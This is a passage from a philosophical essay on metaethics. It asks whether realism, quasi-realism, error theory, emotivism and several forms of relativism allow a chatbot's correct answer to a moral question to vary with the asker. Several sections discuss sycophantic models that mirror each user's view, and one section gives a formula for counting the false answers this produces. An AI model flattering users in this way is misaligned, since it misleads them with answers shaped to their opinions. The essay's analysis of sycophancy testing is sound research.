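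Blackburn treats "It would be wrong whatever anyone thought" as a moral claim in its own right, so he can deny that a theory based on attitudes must make wrongness depend on attitudes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later defended a similar view. Blackburn (1996) considers three statements that Dworkin discusses: that genocide in Bosnia is wrong, that we know this to be true, and that it is an objective matter. Dworkin argued that even the claim to objectivity has only an "internal" reading, on which it is a moral remark and we should assess it as one.

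You may now disapprove of stealing in an imagined world where you have come to approve of it. You can express that disapproval by saying that stealing would be wrong even if you didn't disapprove of it. Salinger (2023), in *Expressivism and moral independence*, describes this as refusing to make your disapproval conditional on your own sensibility.

### Sinclair's defence and its critics

Sinclair states the view that quasi-realists need to reject as a pair of conditionals, where *x* is an act and M is a moral predicate such as "wrong":

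- If we think that *x* is M, then *x* is M.
- If we do not think that *x* is M, then *x* is not M.

On the internal reading, accepting these conditionals means approving of basing moral attitudes only on beliefs about those same attitudes, and rejecting them means disapproving of it. Blackburn thought this choice was a moral one, and that nice people would make it correctly.

The philosopher Nick Zangwill objected that this makes mind-independence look optional. People can give up a moral opinion and still be talking about morality, but someone who thought that calling an act wrong made it wrong would not understand what "wrong" means. Sinclair agrees that mind-independence is part of the concept and tries to show that quasi-realists can explain why.

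Sinclair imagines Freddy, who uses the word "blad" to express disapproval and believes that he always applies it correctly. If someone asks why kicking dogs is blad, Freddy can say only that he thinks it is, or that he disapproves of it. Neither reply gives anyone else a reason to disapprove. Faye also uses a word, "bland", to express disapproval, but she thinks that its correct use depends on what the act is like. She can reply that kicking dogs hurts them, which may well persuade someone. Expressivists hold that the purpose of moral language is to help people coordinate their attitudes and actions. Only Faye's word can do this. Anyone who uses moral words for that purpose must therefore accept mind-independence, even though accepting it is itself a moral stance.

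A chatbot that mirrors its users has a second-hand version of Freddy's problem. If its verdict rests only on what the user already thinks, it gives the user no further reason to hold that view and gives other people no reason to hold it.

C. S. Jenkins raised a different objection. The television character Blackadder may be funny because he starts singing about a goblin, but his being funny consists in his making us laugh. Perhaps, similarly, causing pain makes an act wrong, but its being wrong consists in our disapproval. Sinclair replies that expressivism is a theory of what it is to *judge* an act wrong, and doesn't identify the act's wrongness with anybody's disapproval.

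In *Defending Moral Mind-Independence*, Warenski thinks that Sinclair succeeds only in part. Faye's reason, that kicking hurts the dog, counts as a reason only for someone who accepts a general principle against causing needless pain. For an expressivist, that principle also expresses an attitude, so something has to make it correct and not just a principle Faye holds. Warenski considers two proposals. The first is that a correct principle would survive any changes its holder regards as improvements. But a man might gradually become indifferent to animals, torture them, and regard his new outlook as an advance, and his principles might pass this test too. The second is that correct principles are those which any workable practice of coordination requires. This would exclude the torturer's principles, but it would also make some moral judgements descriptions of what coordination requires,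 and expressivists deny that moral judgements are basically descriptions. Warenski suggests treating these few principles as limit cases that the expressivist analysis doesn't cover.

This dilemma matters for the test because, if "correct" meant "would survive by the holder's own standards", the correct answer to whether it is wrong to torture animals for fun could differ between the torturer and the campaigner. Quasi-realists should therefore reject that definition. They can say that torturing animals is wrong because of what it does to the animals, and that a man who approves of it is mistaken even if he would never stop approving.

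Other criticisms of quasi-realism, even if good, threaten asker-invariance less. Sun (2022), in *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence*, argues that most people, including most philosophers who study the matter, take mind-independence to be a claim about the nature of morality. If it is really a moral claim, as quasi-realists hold, they need to explain why so many competent speakers misunderstand their own words. That demand seems fair, but the correct answer would be the same for every asker on either interpretation. Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, argues that the standard quasi-realist account confuses what wrongness depends on with what it varies with. Two things can vary together without either explaining the other, so denying the conditionals is not the same as denying that kicking dogs is wrong *because* we disapprove of it. Berker offers expressivists a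 better account of "because", but the asker-invariance assumption doesn't need one, since it concerns only whether the correct answer varies, not why.

### Egan's objection about fundamental error

In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Andy Egan argued that quasi-realists must deny that they themselves could be permanently mistaken, even if the torturer they condemn can be. He also argued that this is an objectionable thing to say about oneself.

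The objection starts from Blackburn's account of moral self-doubt. When he worries that one of his moral opinions is mistaken, he is worrying that he would abandon it if he had more of the qualities he admires, such as information, sensitivity, imagination and coherence. Egan calls a belief "stable" if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would make the believer give it up. Other people can clearly have moral beliefs that are stable and false. The standard example is an ideally coherent Caligula, whose enthusiasm for torture would survive every change he regarded as an improvement. But if I am a quasi-realist, to think that my own belief might be false is to think that some improvement would make me drop it, which contradicts thinking that it is stable. So I can't think that my belief is both stable and false, and it follows that I am immune to a kind of error that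 can afflict everyone else.

Blackburn replied that Egan had failed to distinguish changes that are improvements from changes that the believer would regard as improvements. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, accepts the distinction but thinks that quasi-realists still need to say what state of mind "I might be fundamentally mistaken" expresses. His own reply distinguishes "would" from "could". I can believe that my opinion would survive every improvement while admitting that it might not, just as I can believe that the sun will rise tomorrow while admitting a tiny chance that it won't. I contradict myself only if I am completely certain that my opinion would survive, and anyone that certain is already smug, whether or not they are a quasi-realist.

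Bex-Priestley thinks this doesn't remove the problem, because even a modest quasi-realist has to accept that *if* one of their judgements is stable, it is true. No realist would accept that about themselves. But Bex-Priestley finds the result harmless, because quasi-realists can still doubt each of their moral opinions, learn from people who are better at ethics, and change their minds. The only thing they can't coherently believe is that they hold a false opinion that no improvement they would endorse could ever correct.

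I find this reply convincing as a defence of ordinary moral doubt, though it does concede a real difference between quasi-realism and realism.

The asymmetry Egan describes is between the person making a moral judgement and everyone else, so it doesn't by itself make the correct answer depend on who is asking. If Caligula asks whether torture is wrong, a quasi-realist can say that the correct answer is yes, even though nothing would persuade Caligula. Bex-Priestley points out that quasi-realists could be more modest and remove the asymmetry by saying that Caligula's settled judgements are true for him, but they would then have to give up asker-invariance. Bex-Priestley doesn't take this option, being unable to believe that Caligula speaks the truth about torture. Quasi-realists can therefore accept the assumption, but the thin notion of truth also allows them to add a relativist theory that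 conflicts with it.

### Error theory

J. L. Mackie gave the best-known defence of error theory in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He agreed with realists about what moral claims mean. Someone who calls stealing wrong is trying to state a fact about it, that it has a property that gives everyone a reason not to steal, whatever they happen to want. But Mackie thought that nothing has such a property. He argued that moral codes differ between societies in ways that seem to reflect different ways of life, rather than better and worse perception of the same facts. He also argued that a property that gave everyone such a reason would be unlike anything else we know of, and that we would need a special faculty to detect it. In a passage that Schwarz discusses, David Lewis describes the similar error of believing in properties that we can detect and that inevitably make us favour or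 oppose whatever has them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares error theorists to atheists, who understand "God loves you" as an attempt to state a fact and think the attempt fails. An atheist doesn't think the sentence becomes true when a believer asks about it. In the same way, if nothing is morally wrong, "Eating meat is wrong" is false, and the correct answer to "Is it wrong to eat meat?" is no, whoever asks.

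The opposite answer causes more difficulty. People often use "permissible" to mean "not wrong", so if nothing is wrong, it seems to follow that everything is permissible, including torture. Error theorists would then hold a repellent moral doctrine of their own.

They can avoid this by distinguishing the absence of a prohibition from the presence of a permission. Where there is no legal system, theft is not illegal, but no law permits it either. Likewise, an error theorist can say that torture is neither wrong nor morally permissible, because no moral standard exists to forbid or permit it. "Wrong" and "permissible" are then both false of every act, so a model that gives one of these answers to the campaigner and the other to the meat-eater tells them both something false. If "should" is a moral word in Timoneda's question about whether abortion should be legal, then "It should be legal"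 and "It should be illegal" are also both false, and a model that gave everybody the same answer, whichever it was, would be mistaken every time.

An error theorist who takes "permissible" to mean "not wrong" will say that every act is permissible. Others may say that moral claims are neither true nor false, as some philosophers say of "The king of France is bald" when France has no king. Then even the claim that an act is not wrong isn't true, and the question has no correct answer. Each claim has the same truth value for all askers on any of these versions.

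Error theorists needn't want a chatbot that tells everyone torture is not wrong. Moral fictionalists propose to keep moral talk as a useful fiction. It is literally false that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, but true in the stories, so "Baker Street" is the right answer in a quiz. A fictionalist can likewise count "wrong" as the correct answer about torture because torture is wrong according to the moral fiction.

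That answer is constant as long as the askers share a fiction. If different communities have different fictions, the tester has to specify which one the question is about. The usual reasons for keeping the fiction favour a shared one, because a story that helps people cooperate will not help much if each of them hears a different version. But the fiction may leave some moral questions open, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, just as Conan Doyle never settled Holmes's blood type.

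### Emotivism

Emotivists also deny that there are moral facts, but for them a changed answer does not prove an error. A. J. Ayer held that saying "Stealing money is wrong" is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Wright's *Truth in Ethics* (1995) explains that, on this view, realists and error theorists both mistakenly assume that moral sentences have truth conditions.

Emotivists can accept that the correct answer, *if there is one*, doesn't depend on who asks, but only because they think moral questions have no correct answers. On their view, the argument from a changed answer fails because it assumes that both answers concern the same proposition, when neither expresses a proposition. So a model that condemns meat to the campaigner and defends it to the other asker has said nothing false, like a football fan who cheers for both teams, though it may be at fault in some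 other way.

Emotivists have trouble explaining even the question that starts the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moral sentences work like ordinary ones, in that people turn them into questions, put them after "if", and call them true. It is hard to see how anyone could ask whether eating meat is wrong if "Eating meat is wrong" were only an exclamation of disapproval. Quasi-realists keep Ayer's starting point but try to explain these uses, which is why they can recognise an error where a plain emotivist can't.

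A tester who accepts asker-invariance usually can't infer from it which answer is correct. Two realists, or two quasi-realists, can disagree about whether eating meat is wrong but agree that everyone who asks should get the same answer. Among the views in the table, only standard error theory implies an answer to every question about whether an act is wrong.

| Theory | What "correct" means | Why it does not vary with the asker | Constant answer the theory itself selects |
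|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | True independently of anyone's attitudes to the claim | The asker's attitudes are among those that make no difference | None |
| Ideal observer theory | In line with what a fully informed, impartial observer would approve or disapprove of | Every asker has the same observer | None until someone works out the observer's response |
| Divine command theory | In line with God's commands | The asker's beliefs do not alter the commands | None until someone establishes what God commands |
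| Kantian constructivism | In line with principles that any rational agent could will for everyone | The procedure ignores the asker's particular opinions | Whatever the procedure yields, if it settles the case |
| Relativism to the person judged | In line with that person's standards | The standards of whoever is asking play no part | None until someone specifies the person and their standards |
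| Quasi-realism | True in the thin sense: "wrong" is correct if the act is wrong | The condition does not mention the asker | None; choosing an answer takes moral judgement |
| Error theory, standard version | Literally true | No act has a moral property, whoever asks | "Not wrong", for every act |
| Error theory with a useful fiction | True according to the shared fiction | All askers share the fiction | Whatever the fiction settles |
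| Emotivism | Nothing, because moral answers are neither true nor false | There is no correct answer to vary | None |

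## Does speaker subjectivism make the right answer depend on who asks?

Speaker subjectivists think that people who call something wrong are saying something about themselves. In the simplest version, which Suikkanen gives in *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism*, when I say that eating meat is wrong, I mean that I disapprove of eating meat. On this view, an animal-rights campaigner who disapproves of eating meat speaks truly when she says it is wrong, and a man who doesn't disapprove also speaks truly when he says it is not wrong.

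The definition of speaker subjectivism covers people who make statements, but these two are asking a question. The correct answer depends on who asks only if the question is about the asker's attitudes, and the definition leaves open whether it is. So the definition alone doesn't imply that a chatbot should give them different answers, though the theory may sound as if it does.

Subjectivists usually explain moral claims in terms of something more stable than a feeling. One version uses the speaker's moral standard, which Suikkanen describes as roughly what a person is disposed to do and avoid, together with what they tend to praise, blame, admire and feel guilty about. "Eating meat is wrong" then means that the speaker's standard forbids it. Other versions use the attitudes the speaker would have if better informed, for instance if they vividly imagined how the animals are treated.

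Subjectivist views need nothing in the world beyond people's attitudes, so they avoid the strange properties that Mackie thought moral claims require. They may also explain why moral opinions tend to move people to act.

### Dreier's version

The link with motivation led James Dreier to a subtler view in *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990), that moral words work like "I" and "here".

*Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* (Dreier 2009) sets out the philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between a word's *character* and its *content*. The sentence "I live in New York" makes a definite claim only when someone says it. Competent speakers know the rule that "I" picks out whoever is speaking. Kaplan called this rule the word's character, and what the word picks out on a particular occasion its content. A character is therefore a function from contexts to contents.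 For "wrong", the function takes the speaker's moral system and returns whatever property that system attaches to the word.

Suikkanen illustrates this with Peter, a utilitarian, and Julia, who judges acts by what a fully virtuous person would do. When Peter says "Eating meat is wrong", he is saying that eating meat does not maximise happiness. When Julia says it, she is saying that fully virtuous people would not eat meat. Their attitudes only determine which property each is talking about; neither is talking about the attitudes themselves.

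Dreier's version helps with two problems for the simple version. If "Eating meat is wrong" just reports my disapproval, then whenever I say it falsely, I have no disapproval to move me. But people act on false moral opinions as readily as on true ones. On Dreier's version, Peter can be wrong about whether eating meat maximises happiness and still be moved by his opinion. The simple version also implies that boiling babies would not be wrong for me if I stopped minding it. On Dreier's version, my actual attitudes fix the property, so boiling babies would still have it in a world where I felt differently.

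The second improvement makes no difference to the invariance test, which compares two people who actually feel differently.

### Whose standards count when a machine answers?

Suppose the campaigner and the meat-eater each ask a model, "Is it wrong to eat meat?" Let *s* be the person or thing whose standards the question is about. "Yes" is correct if and only if *s*'s standards condemn eating meat. There are three plausible candidates for *s*.

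If *s* is the asker, the two users are asking about different propositions, like the sisters who each ask "Am I the older one?" A model that tells the campaigner "wrong" and the meat-eater "not wrong" has answered both correctly, so a tester who concludes that at least one answer is an error is mistaken. If the model instead tells both of them "not wrong", it passes the test but misinforms the campaigner.

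The earlier bounds on the number of false answers then no longer apply. Take *n* pairs of askers whose standards really do give opposite verdicts, and let the model's answers conflict in *k* pairs. In *r* of those, suppose the model gets both askers backwards, as a contrarian would. Each pair that agrees contains one false answer, each backwards pair contains two, and each mirrored pair contains none. The number of false answers is therefore

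*F* = (*n* − *k*) + 2*r*.

On this reading, if 100 pairs include 30 conflicts and no backwards pairs, 70 of the 200 answers are false. If the model mirrored every asker, no answers would be false. A perfect invariance score on such pairs would prove that half the answers are false.

If *s* is the model, asking it whether something is wrong is like asking a person "Do you like liver?" Anyone who asks the same person should get the same answer. The correct answer doesn't depend on the asker's standards, so the model can't correctly answer "wrong" to one user and "not wrong" to another.

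It is unclear whether a model has any attitudes to report. If it has none, then on the simple version "Eating meat is wrong" and "Torture is wrong" are both false whenever a model says them. The correct answer to every such question would be "not wrong", as it is for standard error theorists. On Dreier's version, the model would have no moral system to determine what "wrong" picks out, so neither answer would be true. In both cases, the correct answer, if there is one, is the same for every asker.

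Soria-Ruiz, in *Expressive inferences & mighty obstacles*, discusses Willer and Kennedy's observation that someone who calls an act okay implies that they have a practical stance toward it, much as someone who calls a dish tasty implies that they have tried it. Users who hear a model call something wrong may therefore assume, perhaps wrongly, that the model has such a stance. Asking the model can't settle whether it does, because its reports about its own attitudes are what is in doubt.

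Subjectivists could tie moral claims to standards other than the speaker's own. According to Suikkanen, some contextualists, who think context determines what moral words pick out, hold that the relevant standards are sometimes the speaker's, sometimes a community's and sometimes whichever are salient. A model's moral claims might then reflect the standards of the company that wrote its rules, just as a clerk who says "That's not acceptable" speaks for the shop. The right answer would stay the same as long as the rules did.

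The second reading also assumes that the same attitudes lie behind both answers. But a model may have attitudes only within a conversation, and may come to disapprove of meat while it talks to the campaigner. Both answers could then be true reports, and the second reading would have the same consequences as the first. The assumption is usually safe for a person who gives two answers a minute apart, but it is a substantial one for a system whose manner changes so much with the prompt.

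The third candidate is a standard that the asker and the model share. Dreier points out that "here" often works this way. If you say "It's here" and I say "It's not here", we can disagree even when we are standing in different places, because in our conversation "here" means an area that includes us both. "Wrong" might likewise refer to whatever the speakers' shared standards condemn.

Each user talks to the model separately, so the overlap may differ between conversations. Even so, it can't make both answers correct. Everything in the overlap belongs to the model's standards as well as the user's, so those standards would have to condemn eating meat and also clear it. But the overlap may settle the question for one user and leave it open for the other. If the model's standards condemn eating meat, it shares that verdict with the campaigner, while nothing that it shares with the meat-eater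 may settle the matter. (This assumes that the shared principles have no exceptions. If they are rules of thumb that the rest of the model's standards would override, the overlap with the meat-eater could point the other way.)

| Whose standards count | Correct answer to the campaigner | Correct answer to the meat-eater | If the model says "wrong" to her and "not wrong" to him |
|---|---|---|---|
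| The asker's | Wrong | Not wrong | Both answers are correct |
| The model's, if they stay fixed | Whatever the model's standards imply | The same as for the campaigner | At least one answer is not true |
| Those the asker and the model share | Whatever the overlap implies, if it settles the question | The same, unless the overlap leaves the question open | At least one answer is not true |

### How a question shifts the point of view

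Linguists have studied a similar choice with words for personal taste, such as "tasty" and "fun". Duff (2019), in *The Locus of Commitment*, imagines Jay talking to Kay. If Jay says "The sushi at Stevenson Cafe is tasty", he means that it is tasty to him. If he asks "Is the sushi at Stevenson Cafe tasty?", he usually wants to know whether Kay finds it tasty. Linguists call this *interrogative flip*, because the question shifts the point of view from the speaker to the person addressed.

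Duff explains the flip by looking at who commits to an answer. Someone who says the sushi is tasty commits to that claim, while someone who asks whether it is tasty commits only to its being tasty or not, and leaves the other person to commit to one of the two. By default, the relevant taste is that of the person who commits to one. If "wrong" works like "tasty", the campaigner's question is about the model's standards, as on the second reading.

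Words like "I", on which Dreier modelled his view, behave differently. Korotkova (2020), in *Interrogative flip and indexical shift are distinct phenomena*, reports that there is no known case in any language of such a word shifting to the person addressed in a direct question. Turkish is a good test because a Turkish speaker reporting what Beste said can use "I" to mean Beste. Yet the Turkish for "Do I like it?" can't mean "Do you like it?" So if "wrong" works exactly like "I", the campaigner's question is about her own standards, and the first reading is right.

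Dreier could reply that the moral system is a separate feature of the context, which shifts in questions even though the speaker stays the same. Korotkova considers a similar analysis of words that flip and finds it problematic, partly because there is evidence that taste words aren't indexicals of Kaplan's kind.

A bare "yes" can't settle which reading is correct, because it takes its content from the question. When one of the sisters asks "Am I the older one?", "Yes" means that she is. If "wrong" works like "I", a model's "Yes" to the campaigner likewise means that eating meat is wrong by her standards.

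A full-sentence reply, such as "Yes, eating meat is wrong," is more revealing. The model is now the speaker, so if "wrong" works like "I", it should switch to the model's standards halfway through the reply. We notice such a switch at once with "I", so "Yes, I am the older one" would be a bizarre reply to the sister. But "Yes, eating meat is wrong" sounds ordinary, which counts against the first reading and fits the other two. "Yes, it's cold here" is just as natural a reply to someone in the same room who asks whether it is cold here.

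The form of the question matters too. In another of Duff's examples, Jay and Kay leave a film that only Kay enjoyed. Jay can ask "That was fun?", which is only about Kay's enjoyment, but he can't properly ask "That was fun, wasn't it?", because that suggests he had fun too. By analogy, a user who writes "Eating meat is wrong, isn't it?" tentatively offers their own judgement and asks for the model's, not for a description of the user's standards. The same is true of a user who states an opinion and adds "Don't you agree?", as in some of the tests for sycophancy.

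These are only defaults. Duff notes that readings about a third person's taste, or people's taste in general, are almost always possible. A user can also make the first reading explicit by asking, "Given what I believe, is it wrong for me to eat meat?" But for the plain question that testers usually ask, "tasty" seems a better comparison than "I", and it supports a reading on which the correct answer doesn't vary with the asker.

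### Why the asker's reading does not license flattery

Even if the first reading were right, a model that repeated each user's opinion would often give false answers, because people can be mistaken by their own standards.

An asker may have the facts wrong. Suppose the meat-eater's standards forbid causing serious suffering for a pleasant meal, and he thinks farmed chickens hardly suffer. If he is wrong about the chickens, eating them is wrong by his own standards, and a model that tells him it isn't wrong has given him a false answer.

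People may also have missed what their own standards imply. A man may condemn eating dogs because dogs are intelligent, and know that pigs are at least as intelligent, without ever connecting the two. If intelligence is what matters by his standards, eating pigs is wrong by those standards too.

Finally, Dreier allows that "wrong" may refer to what the speaker would disapprove of under ideal conditions for thinking about it, rather than what the speaker disapproves of now. The meat-eater might change his mind after a day in a slaughterhouse, and the campaigner might change hers after a year on a hill farm. There would have to be some reason to think the user's opinion would survive such reflection before a model could repeat it as the correct answer.

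Only the crudest version of speaker subjectivism, on which a moral judgement means only that the speaker has a certain feeling, gives sycophancy much support. In *The Objectivity of Moral Judgements*, a chapter of *Ethics* (1912), G. E. Moore points out that such a judgement is true whenever the speaker has that feeling. A model that agreed with a sincere user would then be wrong only if the user had misdescribed their feelings. This defence doesn't extend to a model that infers a user's feelings from an identity label, because a "Faith and Flag Conservative" may disagree about meat with most others who share the label.

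A tester can remove the problem by writing the standards into the question, just as they can write in a promise or a caste. "Is eating chicken wrong by the standards of someone who condemns causing serious suffering for pleasure?" has the same correct answer whoever asks it. If the tester also knows the facts about chickens, they can work out that answer and grade responses against it. So a subjectivist who prefers the first reading can still use the invariance test if they ask a more specific question.

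### When the community sets the standard

Community relativism replaces the speaker's attitudes with those of the speaker's community. On the simplest version, "Eating meat is wrong" means that most people in the speaker's community disapprove of eating meat. If a question is about the asker's community, the right answer can differ between two askers only if they belong to different communities.

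Suppose the campaigner and the meat-eater live in the same town, and most of their neighbours don't object to eating meat. The correct answer to both is "not wrong", however strongly the campaigner feels. A model that tells her "wrong" has flattered her with a false answer. The invariance test works properly here. It was meant to work without an answer key, but in principle an opinion poll could supply one.

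The test can go wrong when the askers come from different societies. Suikkanen recalls Herodotus's story that the Greeks burned their fathers' bodies out of respect, while the Callatians ate them for the same reason. If a Greek and a Callatian each ask whether it is wrong to eat one's dead father, "yes" to the Greek and "no" to the Callatian could both be correct. A community relativist would therefore advise testers to change only the asker's opinion and keep the asker's society the same.

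That advice is hard to follow, because people belong to many communities at once. Suikkanen lists Europeans, Finns, Brits, Brummies (people from Birmingham) and academics. The campaigner may belong both to a nation that eats meat and to a movement that condemns it. Until relativists say which of these counts, a tester who changes a persona's religion or political group can't know whether the correct answer has changed too. A model's community is even less clear. It might be its developers, its users or everyone whose writing it was trained on, although any fixed choice would give all askers the same answer.

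Moore's separate objection to this kind of view is that a man may be quite certain that his society disapproves of an act and still think it right. Conversely, the campaigner knows that her neighbours approve of eating meat but thinks it is wrong. If "wrong" meant "disapproved of by most people here", she would be contradicting herself, and she plainly isn't. The objection seems decisive against the version that defines "wrong" by majority disapproval. It has less force against David Copp's view, which appeals to the moral code that is justified for a society, because a reformer can consistently think that the code her neighbours follow is not the justified one.

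### The problem of lost disagreement

Moore's best-known objection is to the view that a speaker who calls an action right is reporting their own feelings. If one person says "This action is right" and another says "No, it is not right", they seem to contradict each other. But if each is only reporting a feeling, they contradict each other no more than two people who say "I like sugar" and "I don't like sugar". No two people would then ever differ in opinion about whether an action is right, and Moore took it as plain fact that they sometimes do. Community relativists face the same objection only when the two people come from different communities.

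In *Does Expressivism Have Subjectivist Consequences?*, Schroeder (2010) shows how odd the result is. On the simple version, someone who doesn't disapprove of stealing could properly tell someone who does, "When you said that stealing is wrong you spoke truly, but stealing is not wrong." On the first reading of the meat question, a model could say something similar to the meat-eater about the answer it had just given the campaigner.

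Moore's further claim that, on this view, the same action would often be both right and wrong goes too far. The view removes a disagreement between speakers without creating a contradiction. "I am the older one" is true when the older sister says it, but that doesn't entitle her younger sister to say it. Similarly, a subjectivist who has no objection to meat can accept that the campaigner speaks truly without having to agree that eating meat is wrong.

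The usual reply, as Finlay (2023) describes it, is that people can disagree even when what they say is consistent. Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, develop this reply with an example from Mark Twain. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to report Jim, a fugitive slave, and readers believe that he ought not to. If each belief is relative to the believer's own standards, both can be true. But holding a moral standard involves wanting people to follow it, so Huck's belief commits him to favouring reporting Jim, and the readers' belief commits them to opposing it. They disagree about what to do, as two friends do when one says "Let's go to the cinema" and the other says "Let's go to the symphony".

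This doesn't explain why readers also say that Huck's belief is *false*. Björnsson and Finlay answer that "yes", "no", "true" and "false" don't always apply to the proposition someone has just stated. If I say "I was told that Sally stole the money", you may reply "Yes, that's true, she did", agreeing that Sally stole the money rather than that I was told so.

Björnsson and Finlay find the same thing in advice. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts that are about to flood, and a rescuer who doesn't know which shaft they are in can be sure of saving nine by blocking neither. "I ought to block neither" may be true, given what the rescuer knows. A physicist who knows the miners are in shaft A then arrives and says, "No, you ought to block shaft A." On one of the accounts Björnsson and Finlay defend, the physicist's "no" rejects the rescuer's plan rather than the truth of what the rescuer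 said, because with lives at stake nobody cares any longer what was best on the old information. Likewise, readers who call Huck's belief false are judging what "Huck ought to report Jim" would mean if they said it themselves.

If contextualists are right about "no", a tester can't assume that the word always denies the proposition the user had in mind. This is another reason to be careful with one-word answers in an invariance test.

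The account has some trouble with reports of what people believe. Huck believed that he ought to report Jim, and it is not the case that he ought to, so Huck believed something untrue. That inference seems good, but on this view the standard behind "ought" has to change between the first step and the second. McKenna argues in *Disagreeing about 'ought'* that Björnsson and Finlay can explain how advice helps the person who receives it, but not how "ought" behaves when people report agreements and disagreements.

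David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) suggest that many such disputes are *metalinguistic negotiations*, in which people argue about how a word should be used by using it. Two members of a school board may know all the facts about chess and still argue over whether it is a sport, because the sports budget depends on the answer. In the same way, the campaigner and the meat-eater may use "wrong" for different properties and be arguing about which property should have the word and its authority.

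Sommavilla (2023), in *Moral subjectivism and the semantics of disagreements*, accepts that contextualists have several strategies of this kind, but thinks it reasonable to suppose that at least some moral disagreements are about the contents of what people say. Sommavilla also discusses the philosopher Paul Boghossian's objection that someone who says "Child abuse is wrong" is telling people how to behave, whereas someone who says "Child abuse is wrong according to my standards" is only describing their own standards. On the first reading, this problem would be especially acute for a model's answer, which would only describe standards that users already hold.

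Neither reply makes the model's two answers about meat inconsistent on the first reading. A tester who accepts these replies can say the model has taken both sides of a dispute but not that it has told anyone something false.

### Does expressivism collapse into subjectivism?

Quasi-realists and other expressivists say that moral claims express attitudes without reporting them. Jackson and Pettit (1998) argue in *A problem for expressivism* that expressivists are not entitled to that distinction. If Jackson and Pettit are right, quasi-realism is a form of subjectivism, and quasi-realists too have to say whose attitudes a moral question is about.

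The argument begins with John Locke's observation that words are voluntary signs. People could have used other sounds, so a word gets its meaning from an agreement, usually unspoken, about how to use it. Nobody can enter such an agreement without knowing what the word is for. You couldn't agree to use "Fred" as the name of a shape, for example, if nobody let you see the shape. Jackson and Pettit argue that people could likewise agree to use "good" to express approval only if they could recognise approval in themselves. They must therefore have agreed to call a thing good when they *believe* that they approve of it. Calling it good then conveys that belief and is true if the speaker approves and false if not, which is what simple subjectivism claims.

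"Hurrah!" also expresses approval, and Jackson and Pettit grant that it is neither true nor false. They say this is because the conventions for using it are loose. Moral words need more exact conventions, or people couldn't use them to argue in detail about ethics.

Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar replied that agreeing *when* to use a word is different from agreeing what to use it *for*. People might agree to say "good" when they approve of something without using the word to stand for their approval. Jackson and Pettit answer in *Locke, expressivism, conditionals* (2003) with the example of a police line-up. If you agree to nod when you reach the person you believe attacked you, you have settled what the nod is for, and it would be absurd to add that you still don't know what it means.

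Schroeder replies, as others had in narrower forms, that the argument proves too much. Speakers sincerely say "Grass is green" only when they believe it. If the conditions for using a sentence were always its truth conditions, "Grass is green" would be true whenever the speaker believed it, which is absurd. Everyone accepts that this sentence expresses a belief without reporting one. The central idea of expressivism, which Schroeder calls the parity thesis, is that "Stealing is wrong" relates to disapproval of stealing exactly as "Grass is green" relates to the belief that grass is green.

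Jackson and Pettit see a difference between "Grass is green" and "Stealing is wrong." A belief guides our use of "Grass is green," and the content of that belief gives the sentence its truth conditions. Expressivists say that disapproval is not a belief, so the only belief left to guide our use of "wrong" is a belief about our own disapproval. But this argument assumes that only a belief can guide the sincere use of a sentence, which expressivists have good reason to reject. People don't examine their beliefs before they say that grass is green, and it isn't obvious why they should have to examine their disapproval before they say that stealing is wrong.

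The parity reply therefore seems to succeed, and quasi-realists can keep accepting asker-invariance for their own reasons. Even if the reply failed, the correct answer would depend on the asker only if moral questions were also about the asker's attitudes, and people don't usually seem to understand them that way.

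## Does assessor relativism make the right answer depend on who asks?

Assessor relativists try to preserve the disagreement that speaker subjectivism eliminates. They hold that the animal-rights campaigner and the meat-eater are talking about the same proposition, which is true as judged by her standards and false as judged by his.

Under assessor relativism, the truth of a moral answer depends on the person judging it, who need not be the person who asked. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that eating meat is wrong and another that it isn't, matching each user's own view. Anyone who judges both answers, including the tester, will find that at least one of them isn't true.

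### Use and assessment

John MacFarlane developed the most detailed version of the theory, though mainly for words like "tasty". *Making Sense of Relative Truth* (MacFarlane 2005) begins with the *context of use*, the situation in which someone says something, which everyone agrees can affect whether it is true. For example, when MacFarlane leaves his office on an errand, he reuses an old note, "I'll be back in a minute", which is usually true but is false on the days he gets sidetracked. He then adds the *context of assessment*, the situation in which someone judges what was said. An utterance has only one context of use, but people can judge it from any number of contexts of assessment.

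Suppose the sentence "Helen was beautiful at the beginning of the Trojan War" is true or false only by some standard of beauty. An absolutist thinks there is one correct standard. Someone else may think the speaker's standard counts. MacFarlane calls a person a relativist about truth only if they think the standard of whoever is judging the sentence counts. So a theory isn't relativist merely because it says truth requires a standard, since absolutists can say that too.

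Weatherson and Shirreff (2017), in *Relativism*, express the difference in a formula. Let *f* be a function that takes a context, a possible world and a perspective, and returns the truth value of a sentence. The perspective includes such things as a standard of taste, or here a moral standard. Let *c* be the context of use and *d* the context of assessment, and write *w*(*c*) for the world of *c* and *p*(*c*) for its perspective. If the speaker's standards count, an utterance is true when

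*f*(*c*, *w*(*c*), *p*(*c*)) = true.

On MacFarlane's view, it is true when

*f*(*c*, *w*(*c*), *p*(*d*)) = true.

Speaker subjectivists also appeal to the speaker's standards, but for them the standards enter earlier, through the first *c*, which settles what proposition the sentence expresses.

### The intermediate view

The first formula gives a view between speaker subjectivism and assessor relativism. On this view, "Eating meat is wrong" expresses the same proposition whoever says it, but whether someone speaks truly in saying it depends on their own standards. Max Kölbel defended a view of this kind under the name "genuine relativism", and *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism* (Brogaard 2008) applies such a view to "right" and "wrong".

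Brogaard argues for a shared proposition from how people report beliefs, as well as from disagreement. Mary can say that John thinks a practice is wrong without implying that John has any opinion about Mary's standards.

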